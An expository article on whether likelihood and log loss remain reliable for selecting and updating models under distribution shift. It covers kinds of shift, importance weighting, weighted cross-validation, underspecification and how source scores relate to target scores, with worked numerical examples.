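# Whether likelihood is a reliable guide to choosing and updating models under distribution shift

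## What likelihood measures, and what changes when data shift

The likelihood of a statistical model is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Most neural networks are trained by adjusting their parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, to make the training data more probable. Engineers then often compare the trained networks by their likelihood on data not used in training. This works tolerably well when new data come from the same place as the old data, but often they do not. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients, or a language model trained on last year's web pages may be used on this year's. The source distribution is whatever produced the training data, the target distribution is whatever will produce the data in use, and distribution shift is any difference between the two. The question is whether a high likelihood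 on the source is still a reason to choose a model for the target, and whether likelihood is still the right measure for updating the model.

### Likelihood, log loss and perplexity

If a model gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day, and it rains on eight days out of ten, the likelihood is the product of the ten daily probabilities, 0.8 for each wet day and 0.2 for each dry one, which comes to 0.0067. A model that always gives rain a probability of 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.0027. No constant forecast makes these ten days more probable than 0.8 does, so 0.8 is the maximum likelihood estimate.

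Products of many probabilities soon become too small to compute with, so practitioners take logarithms. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of observations. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The two rain models have log losses of 0.500 and 0.592 nats. Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same number. Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, is the exponential of log loss, which is 1.65 and 1.81 for the rain models. All these quantities rank models in the same order on any one set of data.

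Likelihood does not always rank models by how often they are right. If forced to answer yes or no, both rain models would forecast rain every day and be right on the same eight days. They differ only in confidence. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) object to perplexity because it mixes confidence with correctness, so a model with more wrong answers can score better if its confidence better matches the outcomes. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. It is not a fault for someone buying insurance against rain, who needs good probabilities. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and on these ten days only the 0.8 model is calibrated.

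The word "likelihood" is ambiguous, which causes a good deal of trouble under distribution shift. A classifier that diagnoses X-rays estimates p(y|x), the probability of each possible diagnosis y given an X-ray x. It doesn't estimate how common the X-ray itself is, so if given a photograph of a dog, it will still divide a total probability of 1 among the diagnoses. A density model estimates p(x), which measures how common an input is. Language models give both quantities, in a sense, because the chain rule of probability turns a string of conditional predictions, each word given the words before it, into the probability of the whole text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*).

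For continuous data, p(x) is a probability density, and its value depends on the units. Converting people's heights from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, which adds 4.6 nats to the log loss even though the model is the same. A density is therefore mainly useful for comparison with another model's density for the same data in the same units.

### Closest to the source

An identity explains what training by likelihood achieves. Let p be the distribution that the data come from and q the model. Then

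expected log loss of q on data from p = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the average of −log p, which is also the average loss of a perfect model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from data to model, is the average of log(p/q) over data from p. The identity follows from writing −log q as −log p + log(p/q) and averaging over the same data. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the data distribution. If the true chance of rain is 0.8, the entropy is 0.500 nats, and the divergence adds 0.092 nats to the average loss of the model that gives 0.6.

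The entropy is the same whatever model one tries, so minimising expected log loss amounts to minimising the divergence. The lecture notes Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) draw the consequence: as data accumulate, the maximum likelihood estimate converges, under regularity conditions, to the member of the model class closest to the distribution of the data. This holds even if the class is misspecified, that is, does not contain the true distribution. (A class that does contain it is well-specified.)

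But the p in the formula is the source distribution. Each error is weighted by how often that case occurs in the source, regardless of how often it occurs in the target. Suppose the two rain models are used in a town where it rains on 30% of days. The 0.8 model, which was perfect in the old town, now has an expected log loss of 1.19, while its rival's is 0.79. Even a perfect model of the new town would have a log loss of 0.61, more than the 0.500 of a perfect model in the old town, because the new town's weather is harder to predict. So a rise in log loss from one data set to another does not by itself prove that the model has got worse.

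Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a million-word corpus in which the word "Chinese" occurs 400 times. The maximum likelihood estimate of its probability is 0.0004, but the word may be very unlikely in another corpus. Similarly, they advise testing a speech recogniser for chemistry lectures on the text of chemistry lectures.

When inputs are of different kinds, each of two models can be better on some of them, so which has the lower average loss depends on the mix. Suppose model A has a log loss of 0.10 on common cases and 2.0 on rare ones, while model B has 0.25 and 0.30. If 5% of cases are rare, as in the source data, A has the lower average loss, 0.195 against 0.2525. If half are rare, B does, with 0.275 against 1.05. The order flips when rare cases reach about 8%. The models are the same in both comparisons, and A would still have the lower loss on a test set from the source, however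 large.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) defend maximum likelihood in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, but they acknowledge that the average loss on source data is a biased estimate of the loss on the target. Weighting each source case by its density ratio, which is the input's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source, corrects the bias. If rare cases make up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, each rare case gets a weight of 10 and each common case a weight of 0.53.

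A well-specified model of p(y|x) can avoid this problem, as Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3*. For each input x, the true parameters give the lowest expected log loss, again because the divergence cannot be negative. The same parameters therefore give the lowest average loss over any mixture of inputs, including both source and target. Neither A nor B can be such a model, since each does worse than the other on some inputs. The argument also requires p(y|x) to stay the same, which depends on the kind of shift.

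### Kinds of shift

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions of dataset shift terms then in use and found that they conflicted. One paper even used "covariate shift" for a change in p(y|x), while others required p(y|x) to stay the same. The term now usually means that p(y|x) stays the same.

**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays fixed. The inputs come in different proportions, but the probability of each outcome given a particular input stays the same. The example of models A and B is a covariate shift if the input reveals whether a case is common or rare. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) separately lists shifts in which only the shares of the groups change, calling them sub-population shift.

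**Label shift**, or prior probability shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues connect it with problems in which the output causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* gives the example of a diagnostic test that comes out positive for 95% of infected people and 2% of uninfected people. Where 1% of people are infected, 32% of those who test positive are infected. Where 30% are infected, that figure rises to 95%. The test's p(x|y) is the same in both cases, but p(y|x), which a classifier learns, nearly triples for a positive result.

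A **change in the input-output relation**, often called concept shift or concept drift, is a change in p(y|x). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* mentions an extreme case in which the probabilities of yes and no swap for every input to a yes-or-no question. A model that correctly gives one answer a probability of 0.9 on the source has a log loss of 0.33 there and 2.08 on the target. The better a model fits the source, the worse it does on the target. Reweighting the source data doesn't help, because the source contains no examples of the new relation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called the case in which p(x) and p(y|x) change together impossible to solve at the time.

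Without outputs for the target, it may be impossible to tell from the incoming data which kind of shift has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a paper on estimating a target's unknown class proportions, finds that under its assumptions data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. Suppose the share of positive results on the diagnostic test rises from 3% to 30%. Under label shift, about 95% of the positives are now infected; under covariate shift, the figure is still 32%. The counts of positive and negative results are the same either way. Telling the two apart takes confirmed diagnoses from the new population or outside knowledge of what caused the change.

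Shift is a property of whole distributions, not of single cases. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind that the source yields rarely or never, such as the dog photograph among the X-rays. An outlier is a single observation to which the model gives very low probability, whatever the cause. An ordinary X-ray with a clerical error in its diagnosis can be an outlier under p(y|x) without being OOD. A network may also give high probability to the recorded answer for an OOD input, in which case the log loss is low and doesn't reveal that the input is unusual.

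### Evidence, belief and choice

The claim that likelihood measures evidence is a philosophical one, which Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in 1965. Under this law, data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Hacking's chapter *The law of likelihood* (online edition 2016) begins with an editor who guesses that a fragment from a Ciceronian manuscript is unreliable because it contains a blunder that classical authors seldom made but medieval copyists often did. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards built a whole account of inference on likelihood in 1972. Hacking, in his review *Likelihood*, called him the first scientist to write a systematic monograph for that position.

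Under this law, the ten days of weather favour 0.8 over 0.6 by a factor of 2.5, and a positive test favours infection by a factor of 47.5. The second factor is the same in both populations, whether 1% or 30% are infected. Richard Royall, a later defender of the law, distinguished three questions: whether a result is evidence, what one should believe after it, and what one should do. The law answers only the first, by comparing two accounts of data already seen. Choosing a model for the target is a question of what to do, so a higher likelihood on the source can't settle it without a further premise about how source and target are related.

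Forming a belief from data requires a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to give the posterior. In the diagnostic example, the prior was the share of infected people. For a neural network, the prior and posterior are distributions over its parameters. The MAP solution is the parameter setting with the highest posterior density, which ordinary regularised training approximates. A Bayesian model average instead combines the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. If the prior treats every constant chance of rain as equally plausible, the MAP solution after the ten days is 0.8, while the average gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.75.

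The law also covers fewer hypotheses than it first appears to. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a critic's post, notes that the law's defenders generally restrict it to simple hypotheses, which fix a probability for every outcome. A trained network is a simple hypothesis, but a network design with open parameters has a likelihood only after averaging over the prior, which gives the marginal likelihood, or evidence. For the rain model with an open parameter, the marginal likelihood is 0.0020, well below the 0.0067 of the best setting, because the average includes settings that fit badly.

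Model selection and updating use likelihood for different purposes. Selection chooses among fixed candidates, while updating changes the parameters, or the posterior over them, as data arrive. The ICLR Blogposts article *On Bayesian Model Selection* argues that even within Bayesian statistics the right criterion depends on the purpose, with one kind of log loss better suited to picking a model that generalises and another to picking one that keeps learning sequentially.

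Suppose a record holds 1,000 days from the first town, 800 of them wet, followed by ten days from the second, three of them wet. Updating by maximum likelihood on the whole record moves the estimated chance of rain only from 0.8 to 0.795, because the calculation treats all 1,010 days as evidence about a single chance of rain. But if the task is only to select between the 0.8 model and the 0.6 model, using just the ten new days, the likelihood ratio favours the 0.6 model by 54 to 1.

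## When likelihood on the training data is enough, and when it must be reweighted

Maximum likelihood on source data needs no correction if the shift is a covariate shift and the model class contains the true relation. Tian's argument establishes this for unlimited data. With limited data, the estimated parameters differ from the true ones, but Ge and colleagues prove that no method can do much better on the target.

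### The case for plain maximum likelihood

The theorem concerns the excess log loss on the target, which is the fitted model's loss minus the true model's. With n source examples, the excess loss of the maximum likelihood estimate is, with high probability and apart from a logarithmic factor, at most a constant times

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how steeply the expected log loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their true values. I_S averages this curvature over source inputs. Its inverse, divided by n, is roughly the variance of the estimate, so the source data give more precise estimates where the curvature is high. I_T averages the curvature over target inputs, and so measures how much an error in the parameters increases the loss there. The trace, Tr, sums the variance times the target curvature over all directions in which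 the parameters can be wrong. The bound is therefore large when predictions on the target depend on parameters that are poorly estimated from the source data.

Suppose a linear regression has ten inputs that are independent and standard normal in the source, and the target has the same spread but its mean is 10 units away. The trace in the error formula is 10 without the shift and 110 with it, so reaching the same accuracy on the target takes about eleven times as many source examples. The estimate still converges to the right answer, but more slowly.

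Ge and colleagues also prove that, once n is large enough, every method has some true parameter setting for which its average excess loss is at least a fiftieth of the trace divided by n. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant, meaning that its worst-case excess loss is within a fixed factor of the lowest any method can achieve. The constants are loose, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that halves the excess loss.

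The result needs no limit on the density ratio, because a correct model class lets examples at one input inform predictions at another. For instance, if y is known to be some multiple of x² plus noise, examples at x = 1 are enough to estimate the multiple and so predict y at x = 2, even if the source contains no examples there.

### Whether neural networks meet the conditions

Besides covariate shift and a well-specified model, the theorem requires the following:

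- The training loss has one local minimum, which is also the global one.
- The third derivatives of the log loss are bounded.
- The slope and curvature of the loss at the true parameters are close, in the sample, to their expected values.
- The Fisher information matrices have inverses, so every change in the parameters affects the predictions.
- The number of examples exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of parameters d.

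Neural networks do not meet the single-minimum condition, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different parameters with identical predictions. Ge and colleagues extend their upper bound to one mild case of this kind, phase retrieval, in which a parameter vector and its negative fit equally well. But a network with more parameters than it needs usually has directions in which the parameters can change without affecting any prediction on the source, and then I_S has no inverse.

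The thresholds are also far too high to meet in practice. In the linear regression example, the threshold grows from about d for a small shift to d³ for a large one, and with a million parameters, d³ is 10¹⁸. The threshold is at least of order d⁴ for logistic regression, though Ge and colleagues say this figure may not be tight, and d⁸ for phase retrieval. The theorem therefore leaves open whether maximum likelihood does well for deep networks under covariate shift.

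Ge and colleagues argue that their setting is nevertheless increasingly relevant, because large models are expressive enough to be "approximately" well-specified. The argument has some merit. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) likewise reason in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that extra capacity brings a model closer to the well-specified case, which fits reports that very large models are more robust to covariate shift.

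A model's misfit can be small on the source but large on the target. At each input, the model's excess log loss is a divergence, so it is never negative. Moving to the target multiplies each input's contribution to the total by its density ratio, so the target excess is at most the source excess times the largest density ratio. If the source excess is 0.01 nats and no input is more than five times as frequent in the target, the target excess is at most 0.05 nats. If some inputs are up to a thousand times as frequent, the bound is 10 nats, which is too loose to be useful.

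This worst case can happen even with unlimited data, as Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove for least-squares regression in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. (Least squares is maximum likelihood with normal noise of fixed variance.) Their construction has two candidate predictors. Suppose the first is off by 0.05 at every input, so its squared error is 0.0025 everywhere. Suppose the second is exactly right on 99% of source inputs and off by 0.5 on the remaining 1%, so its average squared error on the source is also 0.0025. If the second predictor's source error is even slightly lower, least squares chooses it. If all the target inputs then come from that 1%, its squared error there is 0.25, a hundred times the first predictor's. The class was approximately well-specified, since the first predictor would have done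 well on any target, but the source likelihood did not favour that predictor.

Amortila and colleagues avoid the problem with a different selection rule, which needs no knowledge of the target. It compares two predictors only at inputs where they disagree by more than a threshold, set to at least three times the misfit one will tolerate. In the example the threshold would be 0.15. The two predictors differ by only 0.05 on the common inputs, so the rule ignores those inputs and chooses the first predictor based on the rest. With more candidates, the rule picks the one that does best in its least favourable comparison. The guarantee still depends on some candidate being close to the truth at every input, including the rare ones, which a low average loss on the source doesn't establish.

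### Reweighting the likelihood

When the model class is clearly too simple, an old remedy is to weight the training examples by the density ratios. The classic analysis is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

A three-point example shows what the weights do. Suppose that y = x² exactly and that x is always 0, 1 or 2. These values have frequencies 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in the source, and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 in the target, so the density ratios are 0.22, 1 and 4.5. Fitting a straight line to the source without weights gives −0.21 + 1.63x, which is nearly right at x = 0 but predicts 3.05 instead of 4 at x = 2. The weighted fit is −0.95 + 2.37x, which predicts 3.79 at x = 2 but −0.95 instead of 0 at x = 0.

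| Fit | Squared error on source | Squared error on target | What 1,000 source points are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, no weights | 0.19 | 0.49 | 1,000 |
| Line, square roots of the density ratios as weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 760 |
| Line, density ratios as weights | 0.49 | 0.19 | about 400 |
| Parabola, any positive weights | 0 | 0 | not needed, as there is no noise |

With normal noise of variance 1, log loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so likelihood and squared error rank the lines in the same order. The unweighted line's log loss is 0.15 nats per example lower than the fully weighted line's on the source, but 0.15 nats higher on the target. Someone who chose between the two by source likelihood would therefore pick the worse one for the target.

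Adding a quadratic term lets the curve pass through all three points. Fitting one point no longer means missing another, so the weights don't affect the fit.

Shimodaira proves the general version of both results. If the model is misspecified, weighting by the density ratio minimizes the expected divergence on the target as the sample grows, while equal weights are best if the model is correct. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two, and he derives a criterion similar to Akaike's that estimates the expected loss to help choose them. He also applies the weights to Bayesian prediction, because without them a posterior over straight lines would concentrate on the same source-optimal line.

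More flexible model classes also have this problem. Gogolashvili and colleagues study kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on the kernel. They show that the fitted function converges to the best approximation in the class, where "best" depends on the weights used in training. Without weights, it is the best approximation for the source. The choice of weights stops mattering only if the class contains the true function, and no class of smooth functions, however large, contains a function with a jump.

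### What the weights cost

Weighting adds variance because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this effect, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the three-point example, 1,000 source points have an effective sample size of about 400, because the roughly 100 points at x = 2 carry 45% of the total weight.

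Weighting the likelihood has no benefit if the model is well-specified. Suppose again that y is an unknown multiple of x² plus noise, and that the source and target frequencies are those of the example. Weighted likelihood then needs about 15% more data than plain likelihood to reach the same expected loss on the target. Ge and colleagues prove that the corresponding bound is never lower for weighted likelihood when the model is well-specified, and their analysis of the weighted version also requires a limit on the density ratio. When the model is misspecified, they find cases in which plain likelihood converges to the wrong answer and weighted likelihood to the right one. Their proof that weighted likelihood is minimax optimal covers only certain constructed cases, so it is a much weaker result than the one for well-specified models.

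One compromise is to raise the density ratios to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives plain likelihood and 1 gives the full correction. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that full weights are unbiased but numerically unstable, and that flattening them improves robustness but introduces bias. In the table above, a power of one half roughly halves the error on the target while keeping an effective sample size of about 760. Another compromise is to cap the largest weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that a well-chosen cap can speed up convergence even when the true ratios are known, and *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) also uses truncated weights.

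In practice the density ratios are rarely known and must be estimated from training and test inputs. Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing works poorly when the inputs have many dimensions, because density estimation is hard and a small error in the denominator can produce a very large weight. Other methods estimate the ratio directly, without estimating either density.

Reweighting cannot make up for inputs that are missing from the source, however well the ratio is estimated. If x = 2 never occurred there, no example would receive the weight of 4.5. Maximum likelihood with all three coefficients free would fail too, because parabolas through the two remaining points can take any value at x = 2. Predicting y at x = 2 would require further knowledge, such as that y is a multiple of x².

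The right weights also depend on the kind of shift. Under label shift, each example should be weighted by the ratio of its output's test frequency to its training frequency. Even a well-specified model needs these weights, because p(y|x) changes. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) compares label shift with covariate shift in a small simulation with 200 repetitions, using a quadratic model that cannot fit the true relation and a cubic one that can. The cubic model does as well without weights as with them under covariate shift, but both models have considerably higher error without weights under label shift.

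### Choosing a model by weighted validation loss

Density ratios can also correct the comparison of models after training. Ordinary cross-validation splits the source data into parts, trains the model on all but one, measures the loss on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. The average loss estimates the loss on new source data, so under covariate shift it has the same bias as the source likelihood. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by the density ratio of its input.

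To prove that this works, we leave out one example and train on the other n − 1. The held-out input x is drawn with source probability p(x), and its loss is weighted by q(x)/p(x), where q is the target distribution. The p(x) cancels, leaving an average over target inputs. We assume that outcomes given x have the same distribution in the source and the target, so the weighted score equals, on average, the target loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, the training method or the loss, so it holds for log loss and for neural networks, but it requires the density ratios to be known and finite.

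Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation on a curve that a straight line fits badly, with 150 training points centred on x = 1 and test points centred on x = 2. They used weighted and ordinary cross-validation to choose the power to which the training weights are raised. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. The lowest error possible with hindsight was 0.069. Estimating the densities instead of using the true ones made the error only slightly larger, but the problem had only one input.

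The gains on real data were smaller. Classifiers had to sort brain signals from five people into two intended movements, with training and test data from different recording sessions. Across 14 data sets, a classifier tuned by weighted cross-validation beat the unweighted classifier five times and lost once. It beat the same classifier tuned by ordinary cross-validation three times and never lost. The weighted cross-validation score is unbiased, but a single noisy score can still lead to the wrong choice of model, and Sugiyama and colleagues note that their proof does not address this variance.

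The argument that a sufficiently flexible model makes weights unnecessary applies to training, but weights may still be necessary for model selection. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* points out that a model that is too flexible has huge variance, so someone has to choose the right amount of flexibility. This is usually done by cross-validation, which itself needs the weights.

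### Networks that fit every training example

A deep network can often classify every training example correctly. Like the parabola, it then has no errors to trade between common and rare inputs. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether importance weights still have any effect in that case.

Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, and weighted the two classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had disappeared. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The result was much the same when they deliberately mislabelled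 5% of the training images, and when they trained a language model to recognise paraphrases. Class weights like these can be used to correct for label shift, and in a separate test of label shift correction, the benefit also appeared early and then faded.

The shape of log loss explains this. Once the network classifies an example correctly, the log loss on that example is roughly e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin, the logarithm of the odds the network gives to the right answer. Multiplying this loss by 4.5 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 1.5, because e^1.5 is about 4.5. But when the network classifies every example correctly, it can always lower its log loss by scaling up its parameters, so the margins grow without limit and a difference of 1.5 eventually becomes negligible. For linear classifiers, theorists had already proved that the boundary between the classes converges to the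 one with the widest gap on either side, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

Anything that stops the margins from growing can therefore preserve the effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of it, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. A network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also kept some effect after 1,000 passes, for reasons they couldn't fully explain. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. Their language model took over 100 passes to settle, but engineers usually fine-tune such models for three or four, so the weights would have mattered in ordinary use. However, the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, and neither can be set from the density ratio.

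Later work has explained the finding and narrowed its scope. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain how the effect fades during training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) uses a simplified model of a network to describe the early phase of training, when weights do help.

Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the problem to the loss rather than the size of the network. If the loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially, a weight multiplies the margin by a fixed factor, so it still has an effect however large the margins become. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) derives a factor of Q^(1/(m+2)) for linear models with very many inputs, where Q is the weight and m is the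 degree of the loss, so a weight of 16 and a degree of 2 double the margin. In Wang's experiments, the new loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Restoring the weights' effect this way means replacing the log loss on which engineers usually train classifiers.

When Byrd and Lipton trained a network on fewer images of one class, it assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. They suggest removing examples from the over-represented class instead, if there is enough data to spare.

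These results concern training. Fitting the training set doesn't reduce a network's losses on held-out examples to zero, so the density ratios still change the validation score even when they no longer change the network. When two networks have fitted all their training data, weighted validation loss can still show which is likely to do better on the target, if the shift is a covariate shift and the source covers the target's inputs.

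## How well held-out likelihood predicts performance on other data

Weighting the validation loss requires density ratios, which engineers often don't have. They may not yet know where the model will be used. They usually have only the unweighted log loss or accuracy on held-out source data, so they choose the model with the best score and hope it will also do best elsewhere. In practice it often does, although there is no purely logical reason to expect this.

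### Equal likelihood, different predictions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both give every past observation a probability of 1. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and under the law of likelihood the observations favour neither. But the hypotheses make different predictions about the first emerald dug up after the date. Examining more emeralds before then doesn't help, even if some are held out as a test set. Nearly everyone prefers "green", but that preference must come from something other than likelihood, such as a prior.

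Ordinary scientific models can have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that an infected person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from the case counts. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 15% in the first case and only about 1.5% in the second.

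D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so the model was well-specified. But it did not meet another condition for maximum likelihood to carry over, which is that every change in the parameters affects the predictions on the source. If β and 1/D rise by the same amount, the early predictions hardly change.

In an underspecified problem, a model that works on the target gets the same held-out score on the source as one that doesn't, so the score can't be used to choose between them. When the source and the target conflict, a model that would work better on the target scores worse on the source. For example, D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the source data, so a network that ignored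 them would have had a worse held-out score.

In an experiment with genetic data, D'Amour and colleagues predicted the pressure inside people's eyes from their genes, using linear models trained on a mainly British population. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists usually group them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that differed only in which variant they used from each cluster. All had similar squared errors on British test data, but their errors varied far more on people classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One of the models, which used a standard rule to choose the variants, did slightly better than the others on the British data but no better on the "non-British" data.

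A low correlation is less surprising when the models have nearly equal source scores, since small differences in those scores may be mostly noise. The experiment therefore shows that a held-out score can't be trusted to pick the best of several models with similar scores. It doesn't show that a model that did very poorly on British data would be as good a choice as any of the 1,000. D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of problem in deep networks for images, language and medical records when they retrained the networks with small changes, such as a different random seed.

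### When accuracy on the source predicts accuracy on the target

Source scores can also predict target scores well across a wider range of models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on source and target data. When one accuracy was plotted against the other, the models often fell close to a straight line. Existing theory did not guarantee this pattern. It gave only an upper limit on the difference between a model's two accuracies, based on how far apart the distributions were, and when that limit is loose, almost any ranking on the target is possible.

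The line is clearest on the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, Miller and colleagues measured R², the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected version of it. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images, even though the target images came from later years and each model was judged on the region of the world where it did worst. Most models did worse on the target than on the source, but those with higher source accuracy generally still did better than the others on the target.

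Changing a model's size, the strength of its regularisation, the length of training or the number of source examples generally moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of how this could happen. Suppose the inputs of two classes are normally distributed around opposite means. The shift multiplies the distance between the means by α and the spread by γ, and moves the means in a random direction. If the inputs have many dimensions, a linear classifier's probit accuracy on the target is then approximately α/γ times its probit accuracy on the source. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that is right on 97.7% of source cases is right on about 91.9% of target cases, and one that is right on 84.1% drops to about 75.8%, so their order stays the same.

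The theory assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. Someone who knows the classifier can violate this assumption by choosing a shift that hurts it in particular. D'Amour and colleagues analysed this case for a simple type of network with random first-layer weights. A small shift designed against one network tripled its error but barely affected another that was equally accurate on the source data. A straight line in past comparisons therefore does not guarantee that the same relationship will hold when an opponent chooses the inputs.

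The linear relationship between source and target accuracy can disappear even without an opponent. Miller and colleagues tested networks that look for tumours in images of breast tissue, using a hospital absent from the training data as the target. Networks with 95% accuracy on the source data ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each network's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The images from different hospitals differed mainly in how staff had stained and photographed the samples, which seems like an ordinary kind of shift.

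Another exception was random noise added to the CIFAR-10 photographs. With independent noise in every pixel, the R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that it was correlated across pixels in the same way. Their theory predicts this, because a line appears if the covariance of the inputs changes only by a constant factor. But the theory doesn't predict which natural shifts will produce a line.

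A high R² is also little help in comparing two models with similar scores. If target scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, an R² of 0.99 still leaves a typical deviation of 0.05 from the line. Near an accuracy of 90%, that is about 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the difference between many competing models. The line is therefore compatible with the genetic experiment, because source scores can separate good models from bad ones without ranking the good ones correctly.

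All these results concern accuracy, not likelihood, and a network's accuracy can fall on the line even when its log loss on the target is high.

### Loss on one text and loss on another

For language models, there is a similar regularity in the log loss itself. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They measured each checkpoint's loss on general text and on test tasks such as science questions. For the tasks, they used only the log loss of the correct answer given the question. The relation between a model's losses L_x and L_y on two data sets generally followed the curve

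L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

E_x and E_y are estimates of the lowest losses the model could reach on x and y, given its training text. K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints. The curve always rises, so of two models on the same curve, the one with the lower loss on x also has the lower loss on y. The curve fit less well for some models with high losses, most of which were early in training.

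Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed parts of the training procedure to see which ones moved the curve. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once and the optimiser settings had almost no effect. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model predicts, generally had a small effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Changing the training text had a large effect, and even removing duplicate documents from a corpus moved the curve slightly.

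The table compares three Llama models, each with 417 million parameters, after training on about 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on FineWeb-Edu and another on C4, which are both collections of web pages. The third was trained on The Pile, a more varied collection, without its copyrighted parts.

| Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on The Pile | Average loss on five validation texts | Average loss on five test tasks |
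|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average validation loss, but their losses on the test tasks differ by 0.74. The model trained on The Pile has the lowest average validation loss, mainly because it does so well on held-out text from The Pile. Someone who chose by that average would pick it over the FineWeb-Edu model, which does much better on the test tasks.

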